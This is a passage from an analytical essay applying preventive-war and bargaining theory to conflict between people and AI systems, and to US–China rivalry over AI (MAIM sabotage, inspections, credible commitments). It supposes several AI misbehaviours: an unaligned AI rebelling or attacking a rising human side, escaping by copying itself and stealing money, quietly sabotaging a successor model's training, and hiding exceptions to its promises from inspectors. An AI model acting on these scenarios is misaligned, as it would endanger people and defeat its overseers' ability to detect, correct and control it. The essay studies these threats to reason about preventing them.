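The bargaining calculations assume that a 50% chance of getting all resources is worth as much as a guaranteed half. This would not hold for an AI with an easily satisfied goal. If it had no use for more than 10% of all resources, it would have no reason to gamble for the rest, and at every point in the running example people would rather concede 10% than fight.

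An AI could also value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. If the value it gets is the square root of its share, it would accept a guaranteed 20% at month 12, while a risk-neutral AI would demand 40%. If it were the declining side, with an 80% chance of winning, the shift needed to provoke an attack would rise from 25 points to 41.

Some goals have the opposite effect. An AI that needs at least half of all resources to achieve anything gains nothing from the 36% that its rival would concede at month 0. It has nothing to lose by fighting, though it might prefer to wait until its chances improve.

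Forethought proposes training AIs to be extremely risk-averse. In its main example, an AI values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), so a few hundred dollars is worth almost as much to it as the universe. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. Promising it about $394 is then enough to prevent the rebellion. People would have to offer a risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success more than half the universe.

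Language models can learn risk aversion to some extent. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to act like a risk-averse character described in writing. The two Gemma models became nearly as cautious as they were when the description was in their prompt, while the two Qwen models changed much less. Nobody can safely test whether this caution would persist if a model had a real chance to take over.

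Without special training, the newest models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gave twelve mostly older models a choice between investments and found that all of them were risk-averse, though the degree varied nearly fourfold. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that both models it tested were more risk-averse than people. But *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are less risk-averse. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of winning 20 game tokens, which pays 10 on average, at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, which the study counts as neutral.

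The same study found that models were more cautious when the stakes were higher. In place of a bet worth $10 million on average, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept a certain payment about 8% smaller, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15% smaller, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24% smaller. Discounting the value of war by 15% would make little difference, since an AI at month 12 would accept 34% instead of 40%. But even the worst outcome of these bets paid half the average, and an AI that could lose everything might be more cautious. The bets also all had even odds, whereas an early takeover attempt might be unlikely to succeed.

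Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are calculating expected values. If so, risk neutrality may describe advanced AI better than governments, which would be bad for peace. But Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose, so more capable models are not necessarily risk neutral.

### Patience

Patience makes a declining side more willing to attack, but evidence on the patience of language models is thin and inconsistent. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire that offers choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The models' discount rates were one-eighth to one-third of people's. Under the questionnaire's usual formula, a reward a year away keeps roughly 40% to 60% of its value for the models and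 17% for people.

The questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how an AI would value its own survival. Taken literally, they imply that even the models would be too impatient to fight in the running example, where the declining side has to value next year at least about three quarters as much as this year. But people who give such answers about small sums still save for retirement and plan wars.

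Other studies disagree on whether the models discount the future in any regular way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models' choices fit a hyperbolic curve more closely, one that falls steeply at first and then flattens. An AI with such preferences might plan to attack next year and then keep putting it off. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not fit normal discounting. The choices may not reflect the models' own preferences. When asked to explain its choice, one model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) answered that it had estimated what people commonly choose. Models' explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable, but imitation would explain some of the inconsistency.

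Training for caution might also reduce patience. In experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. That could be useful, since an impatient AI has less reason to attack over a decline that is years away.

### Overwhelming strength

Goldstein concedes that bargaining models do not apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens.

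Near that limit, a deal may leave the stronger side worse off than war. Suppose war destroys less as the sides become less equal, from 20% of the total at parity to 0.8% when one side has a 99% chance of winning. The weaker side would then accept 1% of the total, and the stronger would concede at most 1.8%. A deal is still possible, but if the stronger side would lose more than 0.8% of the total by negotiating and enforcing it, it would do better to fight for everything. Paying a risk-averse AI fails in the same situation. Forethought accepts that no payment is large enough once the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay.

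At the growth rate in the running example, a side goes from a 1% to a 99% chance of winning in a little over six and a half years. The bargaining models apply to that period. After it, there might be no war in the usual sense, because the weaker side could not fight back. The prospect of becoming that weak also gives the declining side its strongest reason to attack while the models still apply.

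### Keeping a war limited

Wars between states often stop short of total destruction. China and the United States fought in Korea without attacking each other's homeland. Schelling argued that these limits depend on conspicuous stopping points that each side recognises and expects the other to recognise, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

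He doubts that people and AIs could reach that level of confidence, because most familiar limits on war protect both sides equally, and many would not do so between people and AIs. An army spares enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but an AI may have no civilians. Its data centres may be in human cities, where people could not attack them without killing their neighbours. Borders do little to contain software that runs in several countries, and a ban on biological weapons would protect only people.

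This argument seems too pessimistic about what the two sides could recognise. An AI trained on human writing would know about borders, civilians and the taboo on nuclear weapons. Each side could also offer a different kind of restraint in return for the other's. Goldstein himself mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists", which here might match each human city to a group of computers. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. But nobody has tested any of these limits, so both sides in the first such war would have to guess whether they would hold.

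A war without stopping points would be worse, but it could also be less likely to start. If both sides expected a limited conflict to grow until it destroyed twice as much, only a much larger shift in power would provoke an attack. This restraint would be much weaker if the AI were deciding whether to attack and most of the extra destruction fell on people.

### Consistent choices

Goldstein's reply is right about statehood, but the bargaining models still require each side to pursue its goals consistently and look ahead. Language models meet this requirement only partly. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, most models ranked investments consistently, but adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither of two leading theories of how people gamble described Gemma-2-9B's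 choices.

More capable models are better at choosing a reward that arrives before a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. A small Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, while leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose the six-month option in at least 95% of cases.

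These tests put all the relevant numbers into a single question. But to start a preventive war, an AI would have to keep the same goal for months, estimate its own decline and act on that estimate. An AI that could not do this would not necessarily be safer. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' realistic scenarios, adding a sentence telling the model to maximise a certain quantity changed its attitude to risk, so an AI that preferred peace might prefer war if its instructions changed.

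## Can the threat of attack stop a rival from growing?

Growth is often a decision, although Fearon's and Powell's models treat it as automatic, and a rival that notices in time may be able to prevent it by threatening to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than from faster economic growth. Such investment takes time to pay off. A state may need years to build a nuclear weapon, and a stronger rival can attack before then. If the rival is sure to notice, the weaker state gains nothing by starting, so it doesn't start, and the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without being carried out.

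According to Political Violence at a Glance, this means that Fearon's commitment problem never causes war when power comes from fully visible investments with a delayed return. The rising side still can't promise to be generous once it is strong, but it never becomes strong enough for the promise to matter. War becomes possible when a state can hide what it is doing, because it may then try to arm in secret and present its rival with the finished result. The rival knows this and may attack without good evidence that the state is arming.

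### When a build-up pays

Suppose the rising side in the running example keeps a 20% chance of winning a war unless it builds up. The build-up uses 5% of everything at stake and raises that chance to 80%. A war still destroys 20% of everything at stake.

- If the rising side abstains, it keeps **0.20**.
- If it builds up unnoticed, it can win 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by force and can insist on that much in peace. Subtracting the cost leaves **0.59**.
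- If its rival notices and attacks early, the rising side can expect 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from the war. Subtracting the cost leaves **0.11**.

If *q* is the chance of detection, the build-up is worth 0.59 − 0.48*q* to the rising side. Unless *q* exceeds about **81%**, this is more than the 0.20 it would get without the build-up. Detection has to be this reliable because the rising side would gain 0.39 if it escaped detection and lose only 0.09 if it were detected.

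The threat is believable because an early attack is worth 0.64 to the rival, while a completed build-up would leave it with at most 0.36. A build-up below Powell's 25-point threshold would not be worth a war, so the rising side could try to grow in small steps. However, a rival that looked ahead would also count the steps still to come.

### Attacking on suspicion

A rival that sees no build-up must still judge how likely a hidden one is. If it waits, it keeps 0.80 when there is no build-up but ends up with 0.36 when there is a hidden one. An attack is worth 0.64 in both cases, so the rival should attack if it thinks a hidden build-up is more than about 36% likely.

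With a 50% chance of detection, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the rising side never armed, its rival would not attack without evidence, so arming would become worthwhile. But if it always armed, its rival would always attack, and the rising side would do better not to arm. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose partly at random. The rising side arms about 53% of the time, and its rival attacks 75% of the time when it sees no evidence of arming. War breaks out in about 82% of cases, and in more than two fifths of those wars the rising side was not arming. If the chance of detection were above 81%, the rising side would not arm and there would be no war.

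Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way. The United States could not be sure whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme, and it attacked when Iraq did not have one. Political Violence at a Glance quotes an objection from the political scientist David Lake, who saw little uncertainty because nearly everyone in the American government was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. The objection has some force, because the attacker in the model knows that it may be wrong, and a government that has misread the evidence makes a different kind of mistake. Better information could have prevented the war in either case.

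Iraq could have provided that information but turned weapons inspectors away. One reason, according to *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), is that Saddam Hussein feared inspectors would record the location and number of his weapons, and that his enemies would use the details against him. An innocent state can therefore look guilty because it is dangerous to be open. An AI company that refuses inspection might similarly be protecting its trade secrets.

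### How visible is AI growth?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is much harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Nuclear programmes need facilities that have few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are closely connected and often work identically. An inspector would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

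Computing power is the easiest part to see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) point out that satellites can find undeclared data centres. They also report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. So a state that counted its rival's chips would have a fair idea of how capable its rival's AI was.

However, that correlation is across models of very different sizes, so projects of similar size could still produce surprises. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than American companies did on leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of its success. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations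 said they had been surprised. Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much as chips, and satellites cannot detect any of them.

Watching only chips could lead to both false alarms and missed advances. In Arnold's examples, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new model design. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information understating its own progress.

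Even developers do not fully know what their models can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Further training and added tools can also make a finished model considerably more capable. A foreign government has to judge all this without the kind of internal data that Anthropic gave METR.

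The chance of detecting a very large new data centre may well be above 81%, but the chance of detecting a better algorithm is probably far below that. A threat of attack might therefore stop rivals from building very large data centres and push them towards improving their algorithms, which would make the next shift in power harder to detect.

The other condition, a delay before the investment pays off, is also doubtful for AI. Political Violence at a Glance gives the example of a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide, which would take decades to build, giving the United States plenty of time to respond. A better algorithm could take effect as soon as its developers install it on chips they already have.

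### Growth that nobody chooses

A threat can deter growth only if somebody is able to stop that growth, which may not be true of some AI growth. As MIRI points out, abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. A company that only wants to sell a programming assistant could shift the balance of power without anyone deciding to. The company's government might not think of itself as arming, and might hesitate to interfere for fear of losing to a rival.

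Governments could still order companies to stop, so this growth is less automatic than population growth. But the order would have to cover a large part of the AI industry, and a country would lose far more by giving that up than by giving up a weapons programme. The larger the share of growth that comes from ordinary commerce, the closer the situation is to Fearon's original model, in which no threat can deter the growth.

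### The proposal to threaten AI projects

The best-known plan to use such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for rival states, mainly the United States and China. They argue that a state trying to get far ahead in AI endangers the others, because it may lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate them. The others would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage any state from attempting it.

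The sabotage would start with spying and move to covert interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants would come next, followed by missiles and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think a state could not protect its project well, because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build and is still exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They want states to avoid such fortifications, explain in advance how they would escalate, and put large data centres far from cities.

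The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The superpowers threatened to retaliate, whereas MAIM threatens a state that has not attacked anyone, which makes it much closer to the threat in Debs and Monteiro's model. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and use it to defend MAIM. To the objection that a state might not know who had sabotaged it or might be unable to strike back, they answer that MAIM does not require it to do either, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, even if it could not identify the saboteur.

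### Where to draw the line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which of these steps would justify an attack. A rival could keep taking steps too small to fight over, as the rising side could in the example above.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at AI research that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of development into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the line does not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

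A vague red line probably works better for attacks on the power grid than it would for AI. States have little reason to come close to destroying the American grid, but AI companies have a commercial reason to automate a little more of their research every month. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, companies have already automated a meaningful part of that research. A vague line would leave each state guessing how much more automation it could allow before a rival attacked.

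The line also comes late. MIRI worries that very little time would pass between an AI that can do research alone and one that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this time at months to years. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them, since other states can see both. This earlier line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also weaken the threat, because crossing it shifts power less, and a state may not think a small shift is worth a war.

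Inspections could make a later line workable. But MIRI sees a circular problem, because states would need threats to obtain inspections, and they need inspections to know when to carry out the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with spying and move to inspections once the danger of sabotage makes openness attractive. That is plausible for large data centres, but less so for ideas in researchers' heads.

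They also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They may be right that critics blame MAIM for problems it did not create. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack keeps the peace only if the build-up is visible, and it doesn't matter why visibility is poor.

### Racing past the danger point

The threat could make a rival hurry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. A state close to superintelligence would be in danger only until it succeeded, so each state would have reason to finish quickly and in secret. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND pointed out that a state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project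 as it would from sabotage.

In the example, the threat is weaker if a rival that catches the build-up sabotages it instead of going to war. The rising side then loses only the 0.05 it spent and keeps its 0.20. Building up is still worthwhile unless the rival has more than about an 89% chance of both noticing the build-up and stopping it, compared with 81% when the penalty was war. A rival that noticed 95% of build-ups and stopped 90% of those it noticed would stop only 85.5% overall, which is too few to deter the rising side.

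Real sabotage may be less effective than that. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Developers can also restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them, and thinks a state would have to threaten wider attacks to deter a determined rival.

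Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. A more expensive build-up is easier to deter. If it cost 0.20 instead of 0.05, a 55% chance of successful sabotage would be enough. But protection also makes sabotage more likely to fail, so it could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall.

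Critics also doubt that states would carry out the threat. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI projects are exposed at present, because their data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat, most companies have poor security, and chip supplies are fragile. This exposure makes an attack more likely to succeed but does not reduce the danger of retaliation.

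Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make those projects and the rest of society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Mazarr's proposal rests partly on how he expects superintelligence to emerge: unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment that gives one side complete dominance. That would make a sudden crisis less likely, but it wouldn't remove the motive for preventive war, since a patient side may prefer war even to its own gradual decline.

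### Limited attacks

In the exercises that MIRI's essay describes, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides' progress but did not stop it. It failed as deterrence, though slowing a rival can be useful in itself.

*Hassling* (Schram, 2021) models limited military operations that weaken a rising state. In the model, these operations can prevent a larger war because a smaller shift in power leaves room for a deal, although politicians and scholars often fear that they will escalate. One of the paper's cases is Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor. Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack, bombed the reactor, and did not go on to fight a wider war. The other cases are American operations against Iraq between 1991 and 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Those two ended in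 full invasions, so limited attacks may only postpone a war.

Both sides might prefer this, as the running example shows. Suppose limited attacks destroy 5% of everything and hold the rising side's eventual chance of winning to 40% instead of 80%. The rising side could then win about 0.30 of the original total by force, leaving up to 0.65 for its rival. A preventive war would be worth 0.16 to the rising side and 0.64 to its rival, so limited attacks would leave the rising side with almost twice as much, and its rival could get very slightly more.

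*Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason why low-level conflict may prevent a major war. If the low-level conflict would continue even after a major war, winning that war would be worth less, so the declining side would have less reason to start it. On this account, limited attacks could help prevent a major war even if they did not slow the rising side.

Being good at limited attacks can also backfire. In Schram's 2020 model, the rising side chooses how much to invest without knowing exactly how well its rival can carry out such attacks. If it expects a limited attack rather than a war, it may take a larger risk. Schram applies this to Saddam Hussein. In 1998, after Iraq turned away inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days, and Saddam may have expected something similar in 2003. If the United States had been worse at limited attacks, he might have seen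 a greater danger of invasion and been more open.

A state can also lose the benefit of being unpredictable. A rising rival that is unsure whether an investment would bring war may invest less than it safely could. Once the rival knows that the state has a limited response it can use with little loss, the rival can choose the largest investment that will not provoke a war.

Repeated attacks can also make a rival's growth harder to track, as the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did with its enriched uranium. Since a threat of preventive attack depends on detecting growth, each limited strike may weaken later threats.

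### When the target is an unaligned AI

A threat deters only if the target is better off obeying it. A state that stops arming usually survives, but people who discover an unaligned AI may shut it down whether or not it was growing. Suppose an AI that does not build up still has a 50% chance of being shut down and left with nothing. Not building up is then worth 0.10 to the AI instead of 0.20. Building up is worth 0.11 even if people are certain to detect it and attack, so better detection cannot deter the AI. The threat would work only if the AI believed that people would spare it for not building up.

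The AI may also have no choice about growing. If a company still controls it, it grows because the company trains it or gives it more chips. People can then threaten the company or its government, which can choose whether it grows. MAIM fits this case fairly well, because Hendrycks and colleagues count possible loss of control as a reason for sabotage. States could use the threat of sabotage to discourage careless projects before one produces an unaligned AI.

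MAIM fits much less well after an AI has escaped. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money to pay for larger projects. There would be no single project to sabotage, and the AI would be using machines that people need. They say that MAIM requires dangerous capabilities to stay with rational actors, and nobody could be sure how an escaped AI would respond to a threat. But the AI would still need chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to record where advanced chips are and manufacturers to add software that disables a chip if someone moves it to an unauthorised place. These measures could limit the AI's growth even if it ignored every threat.

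Schram's warning about limited attacks also applies to stolen computing power. If people only ever respond by taking it back, an AI risks little by stealing as much as it can. A harsher response might deter theft, but an AI that expects to be destroyed once caught has little reason to stop at theft.

An unaligned AI in decline could try to stop the human side from growing instead. It could easily see that growth, since companies announce new models and data centres are easy to find. A threat would be less useful, because many companies and governments contribute to the growth and none could stop all of it. Limited attacks might suit the AI better. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. An unaligned AI that a company trusted to help train its next model could quietly make that model worse, and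 the company might blame the disappointing result on bad luck.

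## Can the faster-growing side make a promise the other can trust?

A declining side that cannot stop its rival from growing might still stay at peace if it trusted the rival to share the gains. In the running example, the declining side can secure 0.64 of everything by fighting at month 0. At month 24 the rising side can win 0.64 by force, so it can credibly promise the declining side only 0.36. A very patient declining side therefore needs a binding promise of at least 0.28 more to stay at peace.

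The rising side would also gain from such a promise, because it would keep 0.36 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war at month 0. But at month 24 it would gain at least 0.28 by breaking the promise. If it is also the better bargainer, it could threaten war and push its rival down to 0.16, which would raise the gain to 0.48. A remedy has to reduce this gain or outweigh it.

### Bargaining over strength itself

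Fearon suggested in 1995 that a rising side could give up some of the sources of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011) modeled this idea in *Bargaining over power*. Two sides bargain over territory and over the military resources that determine who would win a war. In the model, war never happens if every offer can include both, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising side hands over military resources now, so it will later be too weak to demand more than it promised, and its rival does not have to trust it.

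In the running example, a rising side whose chance of winning is *p* can credibly leave its rival 1 − 0.8*p*. Attacking at month 0 is worth 0.64 to the rival. Peace could be worth at least as much if the rising side stopped gaining by the time *p* reached 45%, after about ten months. That assumes the rival receives everything that peace saves. If the rising side keeps those savings, a very patient rival would rather attack than let *p* rise above 20%. The safe limit on *p* is therefore between 20% and 45%, depending on who bargains better.

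States have made deals to limit or monitor a rising power's ability to arm. After the First World War, the United States set out to build a navy "second to none", and one of President Wilson's advisers warned him that relations with Britain were starting to resemble those between Britain and Germany before 1914. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their fleets, and the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, Germany and other countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority. It could not use force, but it could monitor production and impose fines, so it would have detected secret rearmament early. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, it also let the German economy grow. A body that tracked advanced chips might do something similar for AI.

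These cases show that rivals can bargain over power, but not that they would have fought without a deal. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than the historical record suggests, because a state that expects its growth to alarm others may limit that growth without saying so. That is plausible but very hard to test. Domestic opposition can also undo a deal. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, who had accepted a further naval agreement, and Japan later abandoned the limits.

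Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI, but a speed limit may only postpone the problem. A declining side that values next year 95% as much as this year could still attack unless the limit slowed the doubling of the ratio between the two sides from every six months to about every three years. A common ceiling would work better. If neither side may double its resources faster than every six months, the ratio stays at 1 to 4 for as long as the ceiling holds. Only the faster side would give anything up, and it would do so to avoid a war.

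Strength is harder to limit when it consists of knowledge, because a developer cannot unlearn an algorithm the way it can scrap chips. Chadefaux answers that knowledge wins wars only when combined with material things, so a side can offset a gain in one by giving up some of the other. If strength is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, a side whose software becomes twice as efficient every year must give up half its chips every year to keep its strength constant. Few would accept this, and inspectors would have to measure the efficiency of software that its owner wants to keep secret.

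A side that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-player model, this alone can cause a war even when the sides can bargain over power. An American government that limited its AI to reassure an unaligned AI would worry about China. An unaligned AI that gave up chips would be more exposed to other AIs and to any government that had not signed the deal.

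### Making a broken promise costly

The rising side could instead keep growing but arrange to suffer if it abused its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would leave them alone even if it alone had very powerful AI. The paper compares four kinds of cost that might make such a promise believable.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it make restraint credible? |
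|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from breaking it |

Sunk and installment costs don't make a rising state's promise credible, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack. The aggressive state would accept the same costs and break its promise later. If an unaligned AI gave away a cure for cancer to show its good intentions, this would prove little, because an AI planning a betrayal would do the same.

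Tying hands usually means making a public promise, so that breaking it damages the state's reputation. In the running example, the penalty would have to be at least 0.28 of everything at stake, far more than the penalty for most broken promises. Voters might not punish a betrayal that made them richer, and a state that dominated the world would need foreigners' trust less.

The rising side can make a larger deposit, but growth shrinks the deposit's share of the two sides' combined resources. Suppose the rising side starts with 20 units of resources and doubles them every three months, while its rival starts with 80 and doubles them every six. By month 24 they have 5,120 and 1,280 units. A deposit worth 28% of the combined total would then be about 1,800 units, or 18 times everything both sides owned at the start. If the rising side had deposited all 20 of its units at month 0, the deposit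 would be worth 0.3% of the total by month 24.

Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that stays scarce, such as historical treasures, or adding to the deposit as the economy grows. Their most practical idea is to keep AI chips in a country that the owner does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the owner broke its promise, and the owner would lose strength as well as wealth. At month 24 the rising side holds 80% of everything. It would have to keep 35% of everything abroad, a little under half of its own resources. If it lost that by attacking, it could win only 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.36 by force, the same as it gets by keeping its promise. It might try to seize the chips, but then it would have to surprise the host and its rival at the same time.

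Intentions can also change. New leaders may care less about a promise, and Patell and Guest add that great power may make leaders more aggressive. If the penalty would not restrain such leaders, the rival stays at peace only while the chance of such a change is at most *c*/*V*, where *c* is what the rival loses by fighting now and *V* is what it loses if the rising side breaks the promise, both compared with a promise that holds. Suppose the rising side promises its rival a payoff of 0.75. Fighting now is worth 0.64, so *c* is 0.11. A broken promise leaves 0.36, so *V* is 0.39, and the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 28%. If betrayal would mean extinction, *V* rises to 0.75 and the limit falls to 15%. A risk of 5% a year adds up to more than that in a little over three years.

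Real rivals may need less reassurance, because they cannot be sure the shift will happen. If the declining side sees a 50% chance of it, the best possible peace is worth 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.60, and a promise has to cover only 0.04. If the chance is below about 42%, the two sides may not need a promise. This supports Patell and Guest's view that modest steps, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force, could help if several are combined. These steps would be less adequate if steady AI progress removed the doubt.

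### Making a broken promise impossible

Patell and Guest call the strongest kind of promise a foreclosure guarantee, because the state that makes it loses the option of breaking it. A state could build AI that refuses to help attack other countries or is unable to. It could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A related idea is a switch that cuts power to the state's own military data centres if sensors detect that it has struck first. This kind of automatic punishment has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint by one party would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

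Both sides would have reason to fool such devices. The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock its shields, and the enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Devices that follow simple rules are harder to fool. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a border only has to detect its location, whereas the lock on a shield has to be triggered by evidence of who started a war.

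A rival would also want proof that no unrestricted systems exist elsewhere, which is much harder to provide than proof that one system is restricted. Growth also makes the promise harder to trust, because an AI that refuses to attack anyone might help design a successor that does not refuse, or invent a technology that people can turn into a weapon. One answer is for each AI to help build the next only if the next has the same restriction, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. It could also be dangerous, because if people cannot change an AI's restrictions, they cannot correct mistakes in them.

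### Promises written in software

An AI might be able to make promises that no government can, because others can inspect its code. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when better design could prevent conflict between highly capable AIs. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's essay in that series, describes two ways AIs could make credible promises. An AI could copy itself and let its rival inspect the copy until the rival understands what commitments the AI has made. Or two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

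Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might even rewrite its own goals to bargain and make promises more effectively. Unlike a deposit, a goal need not matter less as the AI grows. If the faster-growing side came to value keeping its word more than it valued 0.48 of everything at stake, it would keep its word at month 24, however large the total had become.

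This could close the gap completely if the rival could check it. Clifton gives several reasons why the rival might be unable to. AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can design trustworthy successors. Making themselves easier to understand may take time they cannot spare while a rival is gaining on them. Some systems may be so complex that others could predict their behavior only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

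Inspection is especially difficult when the inspector is less capable than the AI. People cannot yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal workings, and a very capable AI might hide an exception to its promise that takes effect only years later. An aligned AI could help people check, but by month 24 it might be the weaker of the two. This is a good reason to inspect early, while the human side is still four times as strong. But an early inspection covers only the version that exists at the time, and the AI could keep an unmodified copy elsewhere.

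The AI may also refuse inspection because handing over a full copy of itself would reveal its weaknesses. As a partial solution, Clifton proposes that both sides send copies that examine each other and report only the facts needed for a deal. People cannot copy themselves, so they could take part only through an AI that they and their rival both trusted to represent them.

Binding commitments are also dangerous, because a side can bind itself to a threat. Suppose the declining side commits to fight unless it gets 0.70, and the rising side simultaneously commits to fight unless it gets 0.36. The demands add up to 1.06, more than the whole, so the two sides fight, although both would have preferred a compromise. Software could make the commitments conditional, with an agreed way of settling any clash between them. But each side might still rush to commit first, or refuse to learn about its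 rival's commitment to avoid being influenced by it. Clifton doubts that making AIs somewhat better at commitment would necessarily reduce the harm from conflict, because AIs might make more threats if their threats were more credible.

### Giving an AI something to lose

An ordinary contract not to attack would do little to protect people or AIs from each other, because a successful attack might leave no one able to sue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose many small promises instead. AIs would have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI could trade a cancer treatment for computing time, and a court would enforce the deal. Both sides would gain from each trade, and a war would end future trades.

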